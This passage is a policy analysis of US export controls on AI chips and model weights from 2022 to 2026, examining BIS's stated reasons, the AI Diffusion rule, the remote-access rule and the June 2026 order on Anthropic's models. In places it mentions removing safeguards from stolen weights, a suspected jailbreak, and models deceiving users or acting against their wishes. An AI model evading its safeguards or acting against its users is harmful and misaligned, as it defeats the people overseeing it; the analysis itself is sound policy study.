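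The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so in November 2026 it applied the new control to the chips. Companies now need a license to send advanced chips abroad if they know that a data center will use them to supply a significant amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data center needs a license if it starts supplying such a customer later. BIS gave data centers that already had such customers 90 days to get one.

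BIS called this a "logical extension of existing controls", because a company already needed a license to ship the same chips directly to those customers. But the control does not apply to a data center in Virginia, since chips that stay in the United States are not exports. A model that a Chinese company trained there would be just as dangerous. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes a bill in Congress meant to clarify that export control law covers some foreign access to computers in the United States.

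BIS's stated reason was that large amounts of computing power can be used to "train and run" advanced models, which could support military and intelligence activities, from weapons development to disinformation. Its list of these activities included "algorithmic theft", which presumably means copying American companies' models or methods. This description covers a very wide range of models, because almost any good general-purpose model can write code or translate intercepted messages, and so could support intelligence work even if its developer did not intend this.

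The threshold of 12 million TPP also suggests that BIS was thinking about more than the largest training runs. It equals 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips work at 40 percent of full speed for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, they perform:

750,000 trillion × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fortieth of the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion rule would have started to control a model's weights. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than ten years. A company below the threshold could still run an existing model for many users, adapt one for a new task or train a smaller one.

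Morrison Foerster explains that BIS counts data centers together if they share work and data as a unified whole. This makes sense for training, because a developer who splits one training run among several sites has to link them. It is less effective at restricting the use of a trained model, because a company could put separate copies in several unconnected data centers, each below the threshold, and still serve many users.

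BIS will decide license applications case by case, although in January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted to put their own chips in data centers abroad. A company might therefore have a better chance of getting permission to rent a chip than to own it. Some difference is reasonable, because a data center's owner can monitor a customer who rents or cut off their access.

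### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the license requirement for data centers. These systems choose which products a shopper sees or which video comes next on a social media app. They can be very large, and companies may train and run them on the same chips used for general-purpose models. BIS explained that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat."

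The exemption is unusual because it depends on what the model does. In 2022 and 2023, BIS sorted chips mostly by performance, destination and market. Under this part of the 2026 rule, if two Chinese companies rent the same number of identical chips, only the one developing a general-purpose model triggers the license requirement. This is strong evidence that BIS saw advanced models as the danger and was willing to let Chinese companies use a lot of American computing power for other purposes.

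The exemption also creates two problems. First, a social media recommender decides what millions of people see, so it could help spread the "weaponized disinformation" that BIS listed among the harms. BIS may have meant only disinformation written by AI, but it did not make that distinction when it explained the exemption. Second, a customer could train both a recommender and a general-purpose model on the same chips, and the data center's operator might know only that the chips were in use. BIS requires data centers to investigate who owns their customers, but this does not reveal what the customers are computing.

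The same rule removed the only entry for AI model weights on the Commerce Control List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created that entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it never enforced. BIS made advanced models its main reason for controlling rented chips while dropping its control on the models themselves. These decisions are consistent if the worry is that China will train its own models, but less consistent if the worry is that someone will steal an American one.

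### Why the rule came in November 2026

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the rule by saying that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American chips remotely. It said the rule would stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. This explains the rule's content but not its timing, since BIS had asked for comments on the problem three years earlier.

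Journalists linked the rule's timing to Nvidia. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Political Wire's *U.S. Moves to Limit Remote Access to Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that the rule followed greater scrutiny of chip exports after "an alleged espionage scandal" involving the company. According to The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the rule could also help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Morrison Foerster cited predictions of intense congressional oversight.

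The scandal probably helps explain the rule's timing, but it cannot explain the original idea, because outside experts had been warning about remote access for some time. The Institute for Security and Technology had called remote access "a path of least resistance" for organizations that could not import chips. It had also warned that selling H200 chips to China would help Chinese companies develop better frontier models.

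GMA Network reported that the Commerce Department had created an opening for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries in May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. In May 2026, the department issued guidance saying it would require licenses for advanced chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China. Once those licenses were required, renting chips from someone else was an obvious alternative.

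In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the House committee's Republican chairman, said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" and that the most advanced American chips were not for sale to China. This purpose is broader than BIS's list of military harms and closer to the aim of keeping a technological lead. His statement also shows how narrow the defense of the sales policy had become. The January 2026 rule had opened the way for sales of the H200, and Moolenaar could exclude it from the most advanced chips only because Nvidia had since produced faster ones.

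### The June 2026 order on two American models

The government had acted directly against AI models five months earlier. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, as Chen (2026) reported in *Anthropic is complying with a government order*. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Export law already restricts technology in a similar way, since showing controlled technical information to a foreigner in California can count as an export to that person's country. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

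The June order applied to one company and restricted a finished American product, whereas the chip rules make it harder for China to develop advanced models. The order kept existing models from engineers in London as well as officers in Beijing. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) describes the controls as "unprecedented". Users who only type questions into a model never receive its weights, so the order restricted the use of a service more than the transfer of a technology.

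The public record of the government's reason is thin and partly contradictory. Chen reported that Anthropic called the rationale wrong, which implies that the company had heard one. Zafar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that Commerce never explained the controls, and attributed them to a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Officials may have privately given the company a brief reason without explaining it properly.

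Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing "national security concerns", according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). That phrase could refer to foreign spies, cyberattacks by anyone with access, or doubts about the company itself. The order applied to all foreigners, which hints that officials were worried about more than China. But this is weak evidence of a particular fear, because a ban on all foreigners is also the simplest order to write in a hurry.

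In October 2026, the administration had a framework for AI models that it had not released to the public. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system. Nobody outside the administration could say with confidence which models it covered. The chip rules, by contrast, came with published reasons that companies and critics could test.

### Dangerous uses, not accidents

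In October 2022, October 2023 and November 2026, BIS justified the controls partly by AI's use in weapons design and by a general fear that AI would make the Chinese military more effective. It gave more prominence to cyberattacks in 2023. The harms in the 2026 rule included disinformation, which Thea Kendler had mentioned at the 2022 briefing. By 2026, BIS had also dropped the long list of battlefield uses from its opening explanation and put more weight on intelligence and cyber operations.

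In all of these cases, the danger comes from people successfully using an AI system to design a better warhead, carry out a hack or produce a persuasive lie. BIS did not mention accidents or loss of control in its statements of reasons in 2022 and 2023, or in the summary and opening background of the 2026 rule. Even the unmanned combat systems on the 2023 list are included because they might work well, not because they might attack their operators. A Chinese model that escaped its developers' control could be dangerous even if the Chinese military had never used it, but BIS's published reasons do not cover that case.

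## The AI Diffusion rule and model weights

On January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the AI Diffusion rule, its broadest chip rule. Companies would have needed a license or a license exception to send advanced chips to any country. The rule also contained what ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* calls the first export controls on AI models. Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the Trump administration dropped the rule two days earlier. BIS never enforced it, but the rule's preamble is the agency's fullest explanation of why advanced AI might be dangerous.

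### The argument in the preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security began by stating that AI models had improved strikingly over the past decade at reasoning, coding and handling images and speech. It said they could also increasingly support "agents", programs that act on other computers or on physical equipment. As a result, it said, laypeople could write code or use scientific tools that had once required special training.

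BIS worried that AI models could help laypeople who wanted to hurt others. It cited the US intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment for four possible harms: advanced military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction built by non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. Its most detailed example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. Such a model could supply lab protocols and help with troubleshooting, so people without expertise could make a weapon cheaply. BIS also cited a Department of Homeland Security report that raised the same concern about both governments and non-state actors. These were forecasts, and BIS did not describe a case in which a model had helped someone build a weapon.

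The preamble gives nearly as much attention to the benefits of advanced models. BIS expected these models to widen access to healthcare, education and food. It mentioned faster drug development, better climate models and personal tutors, and linked these to the United Nations' development goals.

BIS argued that every export of advanced models, or of the chips needed to make them, makes theft or diversion more likely, even if the buyer is reliable and the country is an ally. But the benefits of AI depend on exports too, because foreign companies may find uses for it that American ones miss. American developers may also need to build large clusters of chips and keep copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. BIS considered these developers' continued leadership a national security interest.

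BIS concluded that the government should control chips and model weights. A model's basic design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, but the model is useless without its weights. Anyone who wants an advanced model therefore has to obtain finished weights or enough chips to train new ones. BIS's earlier controls had kept even small numbers of chips from military and intelligence services in certain countries. The new rule covered large numbers of chips going almost anywhere else.

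BIS expected the delay itself to be useful, regardless of the country involved, because it would allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and to develop "safety mitigations" before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread globally.

### Who could buy chips, and how many

Law firms and journalists usually describe the rule as having three tiers of countries:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
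|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | No license for companies based in these countries, if the buyer certified that it would follow certain terms |
| 2 | All others, about 120 by Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) | Limits on quantity |
| 3 | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial, as before |

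BIS gave two criteria for the first tier. A country's government had to have measures against diversion, and local companies had to be likely to use advanced AI in ways that served the common interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not explain how any particular country had met or failed the criteria.

For the second tier, BIS set several limits in total processing performance (TPP). The last column converts them into Nvidia H200 chips, at about 15,800 TPP each:

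| Limit | TPP | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer's small orders in a calendar year, without a license | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One country's allocation for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved data center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

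Perkins Coie, a law firm, also puts the country allocation at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its allocation and then refuse further applications. The small orders and the approved companies' chips did not count toward the allocation, so a country could end up with far more than 50,000.

BIS based the limits for approved companies on the size of the clusters that developers need to train the largest models. It set them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it thought the most advanced models would require. BIS wrote that users in second-tier countries could still develop "any AI models short of the frontier" under the country allocation. That allocation was generous by the standards of early 2025. If a country put all of it into one cluster, ran the chips at 40 percent of full speed and trained a model for 100 days, the chips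 would perform:

(790,000,000 ÷ 16) trillion × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

This is more than the rule's 10²⁶-operation threshold for controlling model weights. BIS presumably expected either that frontier training runs would far exceed that figure by 2027 or that many buyers would share the allocation.

Companies from first-tier countries could apply for a single authorization to build data centers in most of the world. They could put at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the first tier, and at most 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. For example, an American company with a million identical chips would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have sent at most 70,000 to India.

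### The control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created an entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The entry covered only closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. BIS chose training computation as its measure, as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had, because it considered this "a reasonable proxy" for performance and because developers usually decide how much computation to use before training starts. It said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

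BIS also based the threshold on which models it could still control. It wrote that companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world and that foreign developers offered similar models, so requiring a license would achieve little. It said government experts agreed that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would "significantly reduce the barriers" to dangerous activities. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), BIS did not believe that any existing model met the control's terms. Its case therefore depended on unnamed experts' predictions about models that nobody had yet released.

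BIS had two reasons for being stricter with weights than with chips. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, and after one leak it would be very hard to stop further copies. The harm could also be lasting, because a terrorist organization that obtained the weights of an advanced model might, BIS wrote, "gain permanent access" to everything the model could do. Developers usually add safeguards that make a model refuse to help with nuclear, chemical, biological or cyber weapons, but someone who holds the weights can remove them more easily.

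BIS wrote in one passage of the preamble that it would presume denial for every application to export weights, but the binding text applied that presumption only to users based outside the first tier. Companies based in the first tier could move weights to most countries without a license if they stored them securely. So an American developer could have kept its best model in its own data center in Brazil but would probably not have been allowed to give the weights to a Brazilian company.

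The control also covered weights that foreign developers produced abroad with advanced chips subject to US export law. It narrowed the gap for chips rented inside the United States, because if a foreign company's American subsidiary trained a model there, sending the weights to the parent company would be an export. BIS told US cloud companies to ask such customers about their plans before helping them train a model above the threshold.

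The rule exempted openly published models, however much computation was used to train them. BIS noted that this was its general practice. It also argued that the benefits of open models "currently outweigh the risks", because they let small companies build products such as translation software and let independent researchers study AI safety. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and believed that the best closed models were more powerful than the open ones.

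The exemption also covered closed models weaker than the best open model, since nobody would have much reason to steal them. The effective threshold could therefore rise if anyone, including a Chinese company, published a good enough open model. For example, if an open model matched a closed model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, closed models below that figure would no longer need a license.

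The exemption for open models fits awkwardly with the fear of terrorists. A terrorist could download an open model without stealing anything and remove its safeguards just as easily. BIS promised to monitor the risks of open models and consider further action, but it set no upper limit in the rule.

### Guarding the data centers

To win approval, a data center company had to have no windows in the rooms with the main servers, and either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Independent assessors had to certify its computer security every year. Companies applying for approval in a single country had to explain how they would check that their chips had not moved. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, because a long delay would be a sign that the chips were somewhere else.

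For weights above the threshold, BIS required dedicated storage devices and a limit on how fast data could leave through each connection. If someone could extract the weights through a connection in six months or less, users could reach the model only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the critical speed is:

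1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 15,800,000 = about 63,000 bytes per second

A popular chatbot sends out more text than that, so its operator would have needed such an interface.

Approved companies were also responsible for preventing the use of their chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data. This was a more direct safeguard against surveillance than anything in the main chip rules of 2022 and 2023. The companies had to show that they did not depend on advanced AI chips from China, and they could not let people who had worked for the Chinese government or military enter their data centers unescorted.

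### Which dangers BIS named

The preamble comes closer to AI safety thinking than the other chip rules, but mainly on misuse and theft:

| Idea | In the preamble? | Wording or context |
|---|---|---|
| Help to non-experts in building weapons | Yes, repeatedly | "enable non-experts to design and produce such weapons at low cost" |
| Cyberattack | Yes, repeatedly | "AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks" |
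| Model theft | Yes, a main reason for the weights control | "malicious actors that have stolen the weights" |
| Removal of safeguards | Yes | Easier for anyone who has the weights |
| Safety testing | In part | Time to understand risks and develop "safety mitigations"; no required test |
| Accidents | Only in a quotation | Harm "could occur even without malicious intent" |
| Deception by models | No | |
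| Loss of control | No | |

The line about accidents comes from Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI, which attributed such harm to a lack of "sufficient protections". The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the quotation with the word "Importantly" but never returned to the point. It discussed how people might use AI agents for attacks, but did not consider that an agent might act against its user's wishes.

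Safety testing is harder to classify as a reason for the rule, which would have allowed more time for safety work without requiring any. BIS gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, a part in deciding which open model was the most powerful, but that involves measuring capability, not safety. BIS also wrote that buyers would have to meet "robust security and safety standards", yet the detailed conditions cover guards, networks, staff, ownership and reporting. A company could have met all of them without testing how its model behaved.

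### What officials said at the launch

In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rule would help keep the most advanced AI away from "our foreign adversaries" while sharing its benefits with partner countries. In the same announcement, National security adviser Jake Sullivan said it "ensures frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries". Sullivan also mentioned "malicious actors", but he focused on where companies would build the largest data centers. The same week, the administration ordered federal agencies to lease land for AI infrastructure (Clifford Chance, 2025), which served the same goal.

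Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, spoke of "highly capable models with significant dual-use applications". Matthew Borman, the acting assistant secretary for export administration, emphasized weapons systems and other military uses. None of the four officials quoted mentioned accidents or loss of control. The unsigned part of the press release was closer to the preamble and warned that wider access to advanced tools would help malicious actors make chemical or biological weapons.

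BIS publicly connected the rule to AI safety work. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists a speech that Raimondo gave at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes among the public statements on the rule. This suggests that officials saw the two efforts as related, but it is weaker evidence of why they wrote any particular provision.

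### Objections and replies

American technology companies had warned against the rule before BIS issued it. In April 2025 the chip industry's trade association, SIA (2025), told BIS that the rule was "flawed and warrants a significant rethink". It feared that the United States would "cede global markets to alternative technologies", since countries that could not get enough American chips might buy them elsewhere. It also pointed out that companies would have to start complying on the day the comment period closed. BIS had presented the four-month delay before compliance as a chance to comment, but this schedule left no time to change the rule in response.

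The officials who wrote the rule left office within days, so they defended it mostly in the preamble and at the launch. They argued that the exceptions would let ordinary trade continue, and that foreign customers could still use even the most advanced models over the internet. Clifford Chance also praised the rule, calling it "a step forward for US security and economic strength" in the title of its briefing. These arguments address the complaint about access to AI better than the complaint about lost sales. A bank in Chile can do a lot with a model that runs in Texas, but a Chilean company that wants to build a large data center needs chips. BIS did not estimate how many such customers would turn to other suppliers.

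Partner countries objected to the tiers. *Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defense think tank IDSA, notes that the rule put Singapore, a trusted US partner, in the same tier as Yemen. That tier also included India and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. BIS allowed a government to double its country's allocation by giving security assurances, but this meant negotiating with Washington for access that Germany and Japan received automatically.

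In May 2025, the Trump administration criticized the rule over innovation, paperwork and diplomacy, but did not dispute what BIS had written about terrorists, weapons or stolen models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports that BIS promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. The Federal Register's online record, BIS (2025), shows 67 public comments and an agenda entry retitled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". The formal rescission came on November 19, 2026.

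The rule that rescinded the AI Diffusion rule kept part of its reasoning. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS cited the risk of diversion when it added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, all of which had been in the second tier. But it exempted chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting, whereas the Diffusion rule had limited how much computing power those companies could place abroad. BIS also removed the control on model weights.

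### Concern about models or rivalry with China?

The main reason for the control on model weights is concern about what models can do. Rivalry with China explains part of it, because Chinese spies might find it easier to steal a copy in Singapore than one in California. The rivalry does not explain BIS's example of a terrorist group, or the worry about people with no scientific training. The plan to learn about each generation of models before it spreads would also make sense without the rivalry.

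BIS seems to have had more than one motive for the chip limits. Licensing and reporting would have made smuggling to China harder, and that alone could justify checking large orders from Malaysia. But if smuggling had been the only concern, BIS would have had little reason to set company limits one generation behind the frontier. It evidently did not want the largest training clusters in second-tier countries even if no chips were smuggled out of them. It may have feared the models themselves, or it may have wanted to keep the American lead over every other country. The requirement that American companies keep half their computing power at home fits the second motive better, since BIS considered Britain and Japan safe enough to buy the same chips without a license.

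Competition with China explains most of the remaining provisions, including the presumption of denial and the restrictions on staff. The condition about Chinese AI chips may have had a security purpose, because foreign hardware can contain a hidden back door. The condition would also have kept Huawei out of any data center whose operator sought this approval.

In January 2025 BIS treated access over the internet as the safe way to share advanced models, because the developer kept the weights and the safeguards. The government took a different view in June 2026, when it cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes that order partly to a dispute over a suspected "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. A user can do this without having the weights, so the 2025 controls would not have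 prevented it.

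## Why a published reason may not be the real one

Officials write a preamble partly to inform the public, but also to satisfy a statute, answer foreign governments and win the support of other departments. These other aims affect which of several true reasons officials publish and how they word it, but they do not make the stated reason untrue.

### Pressure from the law and the courts

Officials drafting a chip rule have to work from the purposes listed in the Export Control Reform Act. A worry about Chinese weapons fits those purposes almost word for word, but officials would have to present a worry about losing control of an AI model as a broader threat to national security or leave it out. The stated reason for a rule can depend heavily on the legal power behind it, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) earlier used the weapons argument to restrict American engineers in Chinese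 chip factories. A preamble that omits loss of control is therefore weak evidence about what officials feared.

Courts have little influence on how the government words its reasons, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual judicial review, but constitutional claims are still possible. In the 1990s a law professor, Peter Junger, sued over export controls on encryption software, and in 2000 a federal appeals court held in his case that the First Amendment protects computer source code. A control on openly published AI models might have led to a similar lawsuit. BIS exempted such models in 2025, citing their benefits and not mentioning free speech.

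Officials may also have future penalties in mind when they explain a rule. Morrison Foerster found "significant but contestable assertions" in the November 2026 rule about the legal status of earlier data centers that had given Chinese companies remote access. BIS called the new control a "logical extension of existing controls". If it had called the control a complete reversal of its old advice on renting out computing power, past deals would have looked lawful. Officials may simply have seen the rule as an extension, but that wording would also help government lawyers seeking penalties for those deals.

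### China's complaint at the World Trade Organization

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to restrict exports except through duties and other charges. A license requirement with a presumption of denial is hard to square with that promise, so the United States needs an exception. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns one of the following:

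- nuclear materials
- trade in arms, or in other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military
- war or another emergency in international relations

The WTO's national security exception gives American officials a reason to describe chips as military supplies. Keeping "as large of a lead as possible" in a commercial technology is harder to justify under that exception, unless rivalry with China counts as an emergency.

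On December 12, 2022, China took the first formal step in a WTO dispute over the chip controls by requesting consultations with the United States. Its commerce ministry accused Washington of protectionism and of stretching the idea of national security. The United States agreed to talk but replied that the controls were matters of national security, which the WTO's dispute system could neither review nor resolve.

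The United States had long argued that each WTO member decides for itself when the security exception applies, but WTO panels disagreed. In 2019 a panel accepted Russia's security defense in a case brought by Ukraine, but ruled that panels could check whether the conditions for the exception existed. Three days before China filed its complaint, another panel rejected the American security defense of tariffs on steel and aluminum because it saw no emergency of the kind the exception requires. Even if the United States had lost the chip dispute, it could have blocked the ruling by appealing, because the WTO's appeals body had had too few members to hear cases since December 2019.

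The WTO probably had only a small influence on the stated reasons. BIS published its military argument two months before China complained, and the American reading of Article XXI required no special wording. BIS later denied that the controls were protectionist, which would have been useful in the dispute, but it was replying to a commenter.

### Allies, secrets and other departments

Allies mattered because Japanese and Dutch companies make machines that Chinese chip factories cannot easily replace. Both governments announced controls on advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023, and neither named China as the target. A government that trades heavily with China can tell its voters much more easily that it is keeping equipment out of weapons programs than that it is protecting an American lead. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that discussions with allies had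 contributed to its changes to the controls, but it did not say whether they had also affected the reasons it gave.

Some of the evidence may be secret. In the same rule, BIS said it had made "every effort to share open source information" about its policy objectives, which suggests that officials had other information they could not share. BIS gave no source in 2022 for its claim that China was using supercomputers to improve nuclear weapons calculations. Outside readers cannot tell whether the evidence was weak or classified, so it is reasonable to treat the claim as unproven rather than false.

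BIS made the remark about open sources in reply to a commenter who wanted it to publish the policy justifications for its controls on electronics and computers, or at least show them to its technical advisory committees (TACs), which bring in experts from industry. BIS called the request somewhat outside the scope of the rule, but said it tries to share the basis and policy goals of its controls with these committees, "particularly during closed TAC sessions". Some people in the regulated industries may therefore know more about the reasons than anyone who relies on the *Federal Register*.

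BIS added that it encourages its experts and the committees to reexamine controls "regardless of what the original rationale may have been". This is sensible, but it means that a control can stay in place after its original reason no longer applies, and officials may later defend it with a different one.

Another commenter asked that any licensing data BIS released include applications that were pending, that it intended to deny, that it had returned without action or that it had approved with restrictive conditions. If these figures were broken down by type of buyer, readers could compare the dangers BIS acted on with the ones it wrote about. BIS replied that the law requires it to withhold certain information unless release is in the national interest.

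BIS also consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which have different concerns. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, for example, while the State Department handles human rights policy. The 2022 preamble cites nuclear simulations, military planning and surveillance, which may partly reflect an effort to address each department's concerns. This is a guess, since the government has not published the drafts. Shared drafting also favors vague wording. Officials can agree on a sentence about "national security and foreign policy interests" even if some want to slow only the Chinese military and others want to slow China as a whole.

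Trade negotiations can override a security reason without disproving it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. That November, after Washington and Beijing agreed to a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Officials may have sincerely believed that these affiliates were dangerous and still thought the truce mattered more.

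### Who wrote the November 2026 rule

The first page of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule of November 2026 lists the Commerce Department and BIS as the issuing agency. The rule names two BIS officials as contacts for questions, and its summary begins by stating that Commerce "is establishing new rules". Anyone who read only the opening would assume that BIS had chosen the stated reasons.

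In the press release, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's staff for foreign and military policy. A small group was preparing the rule before its release, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access*.

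Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led trade talks with China in 2025, so his department might have wanted a rule that allowed licenses and commercial exceptions. The November rule has both, but the press release does not connect Treasury to any particular passage. BIS also did not explain why it disclosed who wrote the rule. It may have wanted to give credit or to avoid blame.

The arrangement is probably less unusual than its disclosure. Kendler's use of Sullivan's phrase about the lead suggests that White House officials probably influenced earlier rules too. When the stated reasons differ between 2022 and 2026, the government may have changed its mind, or different people may have written them. For instance, BIS gave surveillance as a reason in 2022, but the opening list of harms in 2026 omits it. The omission could reflect Treasury's priorities as easily as a new view at BIS.

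### "Super Intelligence" in place of AI

In the November 2026 rule, BIS also used the unusual terms "advanced SI models" and "SI chips", where SI stands for Super Intelligence. It explained in a footnote that it was following an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

President Trump signed that order on September 29. It defines SI as whatever US law already calls AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That legal definition is very broad and includes programs that recommend films. It covers any "machine-based system" that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

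Outside the government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities, and people who worry about loss of control use the word often. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, Giella reports. A reader unaware of the order could easily take the November rule as proof that BIS had come to share the fear of losing control.

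The administration had other reasons for the new name. *US diplomats told to use term ‘super intelligence’ not ‘artificial intelligence’* (Lee, 2026) reports that Trump told the United Nations the old name made the technology seem "fake". The White House said the new one better captured the technology's "promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities". This language is promotional, although Trump said in December that the technology "might be too super" at times and called for some care.

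Counting words, which researchers sometimes do to measure an agency's concerns, is misleading here. In the summary of the November 2026 rule, "AI" appears three times, always in the name of the AI Diffusion rule that BIS was rescinding. "SI" (Super Intelligence) also appears three times, always in reference to the chips and models that BIS wanted to control. Researchers could wrongly conclude that BIS had lost interest in AI from a count of that term, or that it had suddenly become alarmed that November from a count of "Super Intelligence" across the chip rules.

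Treating the two terms as one solves most but not all of this problem. Stanciuc notes that the order exempts old rules, so the export regulations are likely to contain both terms for years. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that the State Department also kept its legal language and historical records unchanged. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. If Congress adopts a narrower definition, "SI" in a later rule may not mean what it meant in November 2026. It is safer to record what harm each passage describes, and who would cause it, than to count how often the technology is named.

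### False, incomplete, or one of several

A stated reason is false if it played no real part in the decision. In 2018, for example, the Commerce Department announced that it would add a citizenship question to the census, saying the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Opponents sued and obtained internal records showing that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had wanted the question before the department looked for another agency to request it. In 2019 the Supreme Court concluded that the official reason "seems to have been contrived". No published evidence on the chip controls comes close to this. But the census evidence came out through a lawsuit, and Congress has made that kind of lawsuit very difficult for export rules.

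A published reason can be true but incomplete if something else also influenced the decision. A rule's terms can reveal the omission. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to H200 chip sales that protect American customers' supply. The aim of a technological lead explains these conditions better than any military concern does, but the preamble left out the economic benefits that Trump had cited.

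Sometimes a person has several reasons for supporting a rule, each of which would be enough on its own. In his statement for the Select Committee on the CCP, John Moolenaar supported the November 2026 rule because it closed loopholes, kept chips from people with bad intentions and protected America's lead in AI. He would probably have supported the rule even if he had stopped caring about the lead, so there may be no single "real" reason to find.

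The possibility that a published reason is not the real one matters most for AI safety. Suppose one official fears Chinese missiles, a second wants to protect the American lead, and a third thinks advanced AI models are dangerous in anyone's hands. All three would restrict the sale of A100 chips to a company in Shanghai, and the rule's preamble might mention only missiles. But the first official would allow a large sale to a reliable company in Brazil, while the third might not. Rules for friendly countries are therefore better evidence of motives than rules for China.

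### The case for believing the published reasons

Later officials can abandon a published reason, but critics can then compare the old text with the new one, as happened when the Trump administration allowed sales of chips faster than those it had just stopped. Published reasons also guide the people who apply a rule. BIS trained its staff on the October 2022 controls and published answers to common questions. If its stated concerns had been a pretense, its staff and thousands of exporters would have been looking for the wrong dangers.

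Published reasons also attract scrutiny. BIS received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule, covering 78 topics, and conceded some awkward points in its replies, including that certain Chinese weapons may not need advanced chips. BIS must also report to Congress every year on how its controls affect American scientific and technological leadership. This scrutiny is more likely to expose drawbacks and weak arguments than hidden motives, because BIS can answer a question about motive by repeating the reasons in the rule's preamble.

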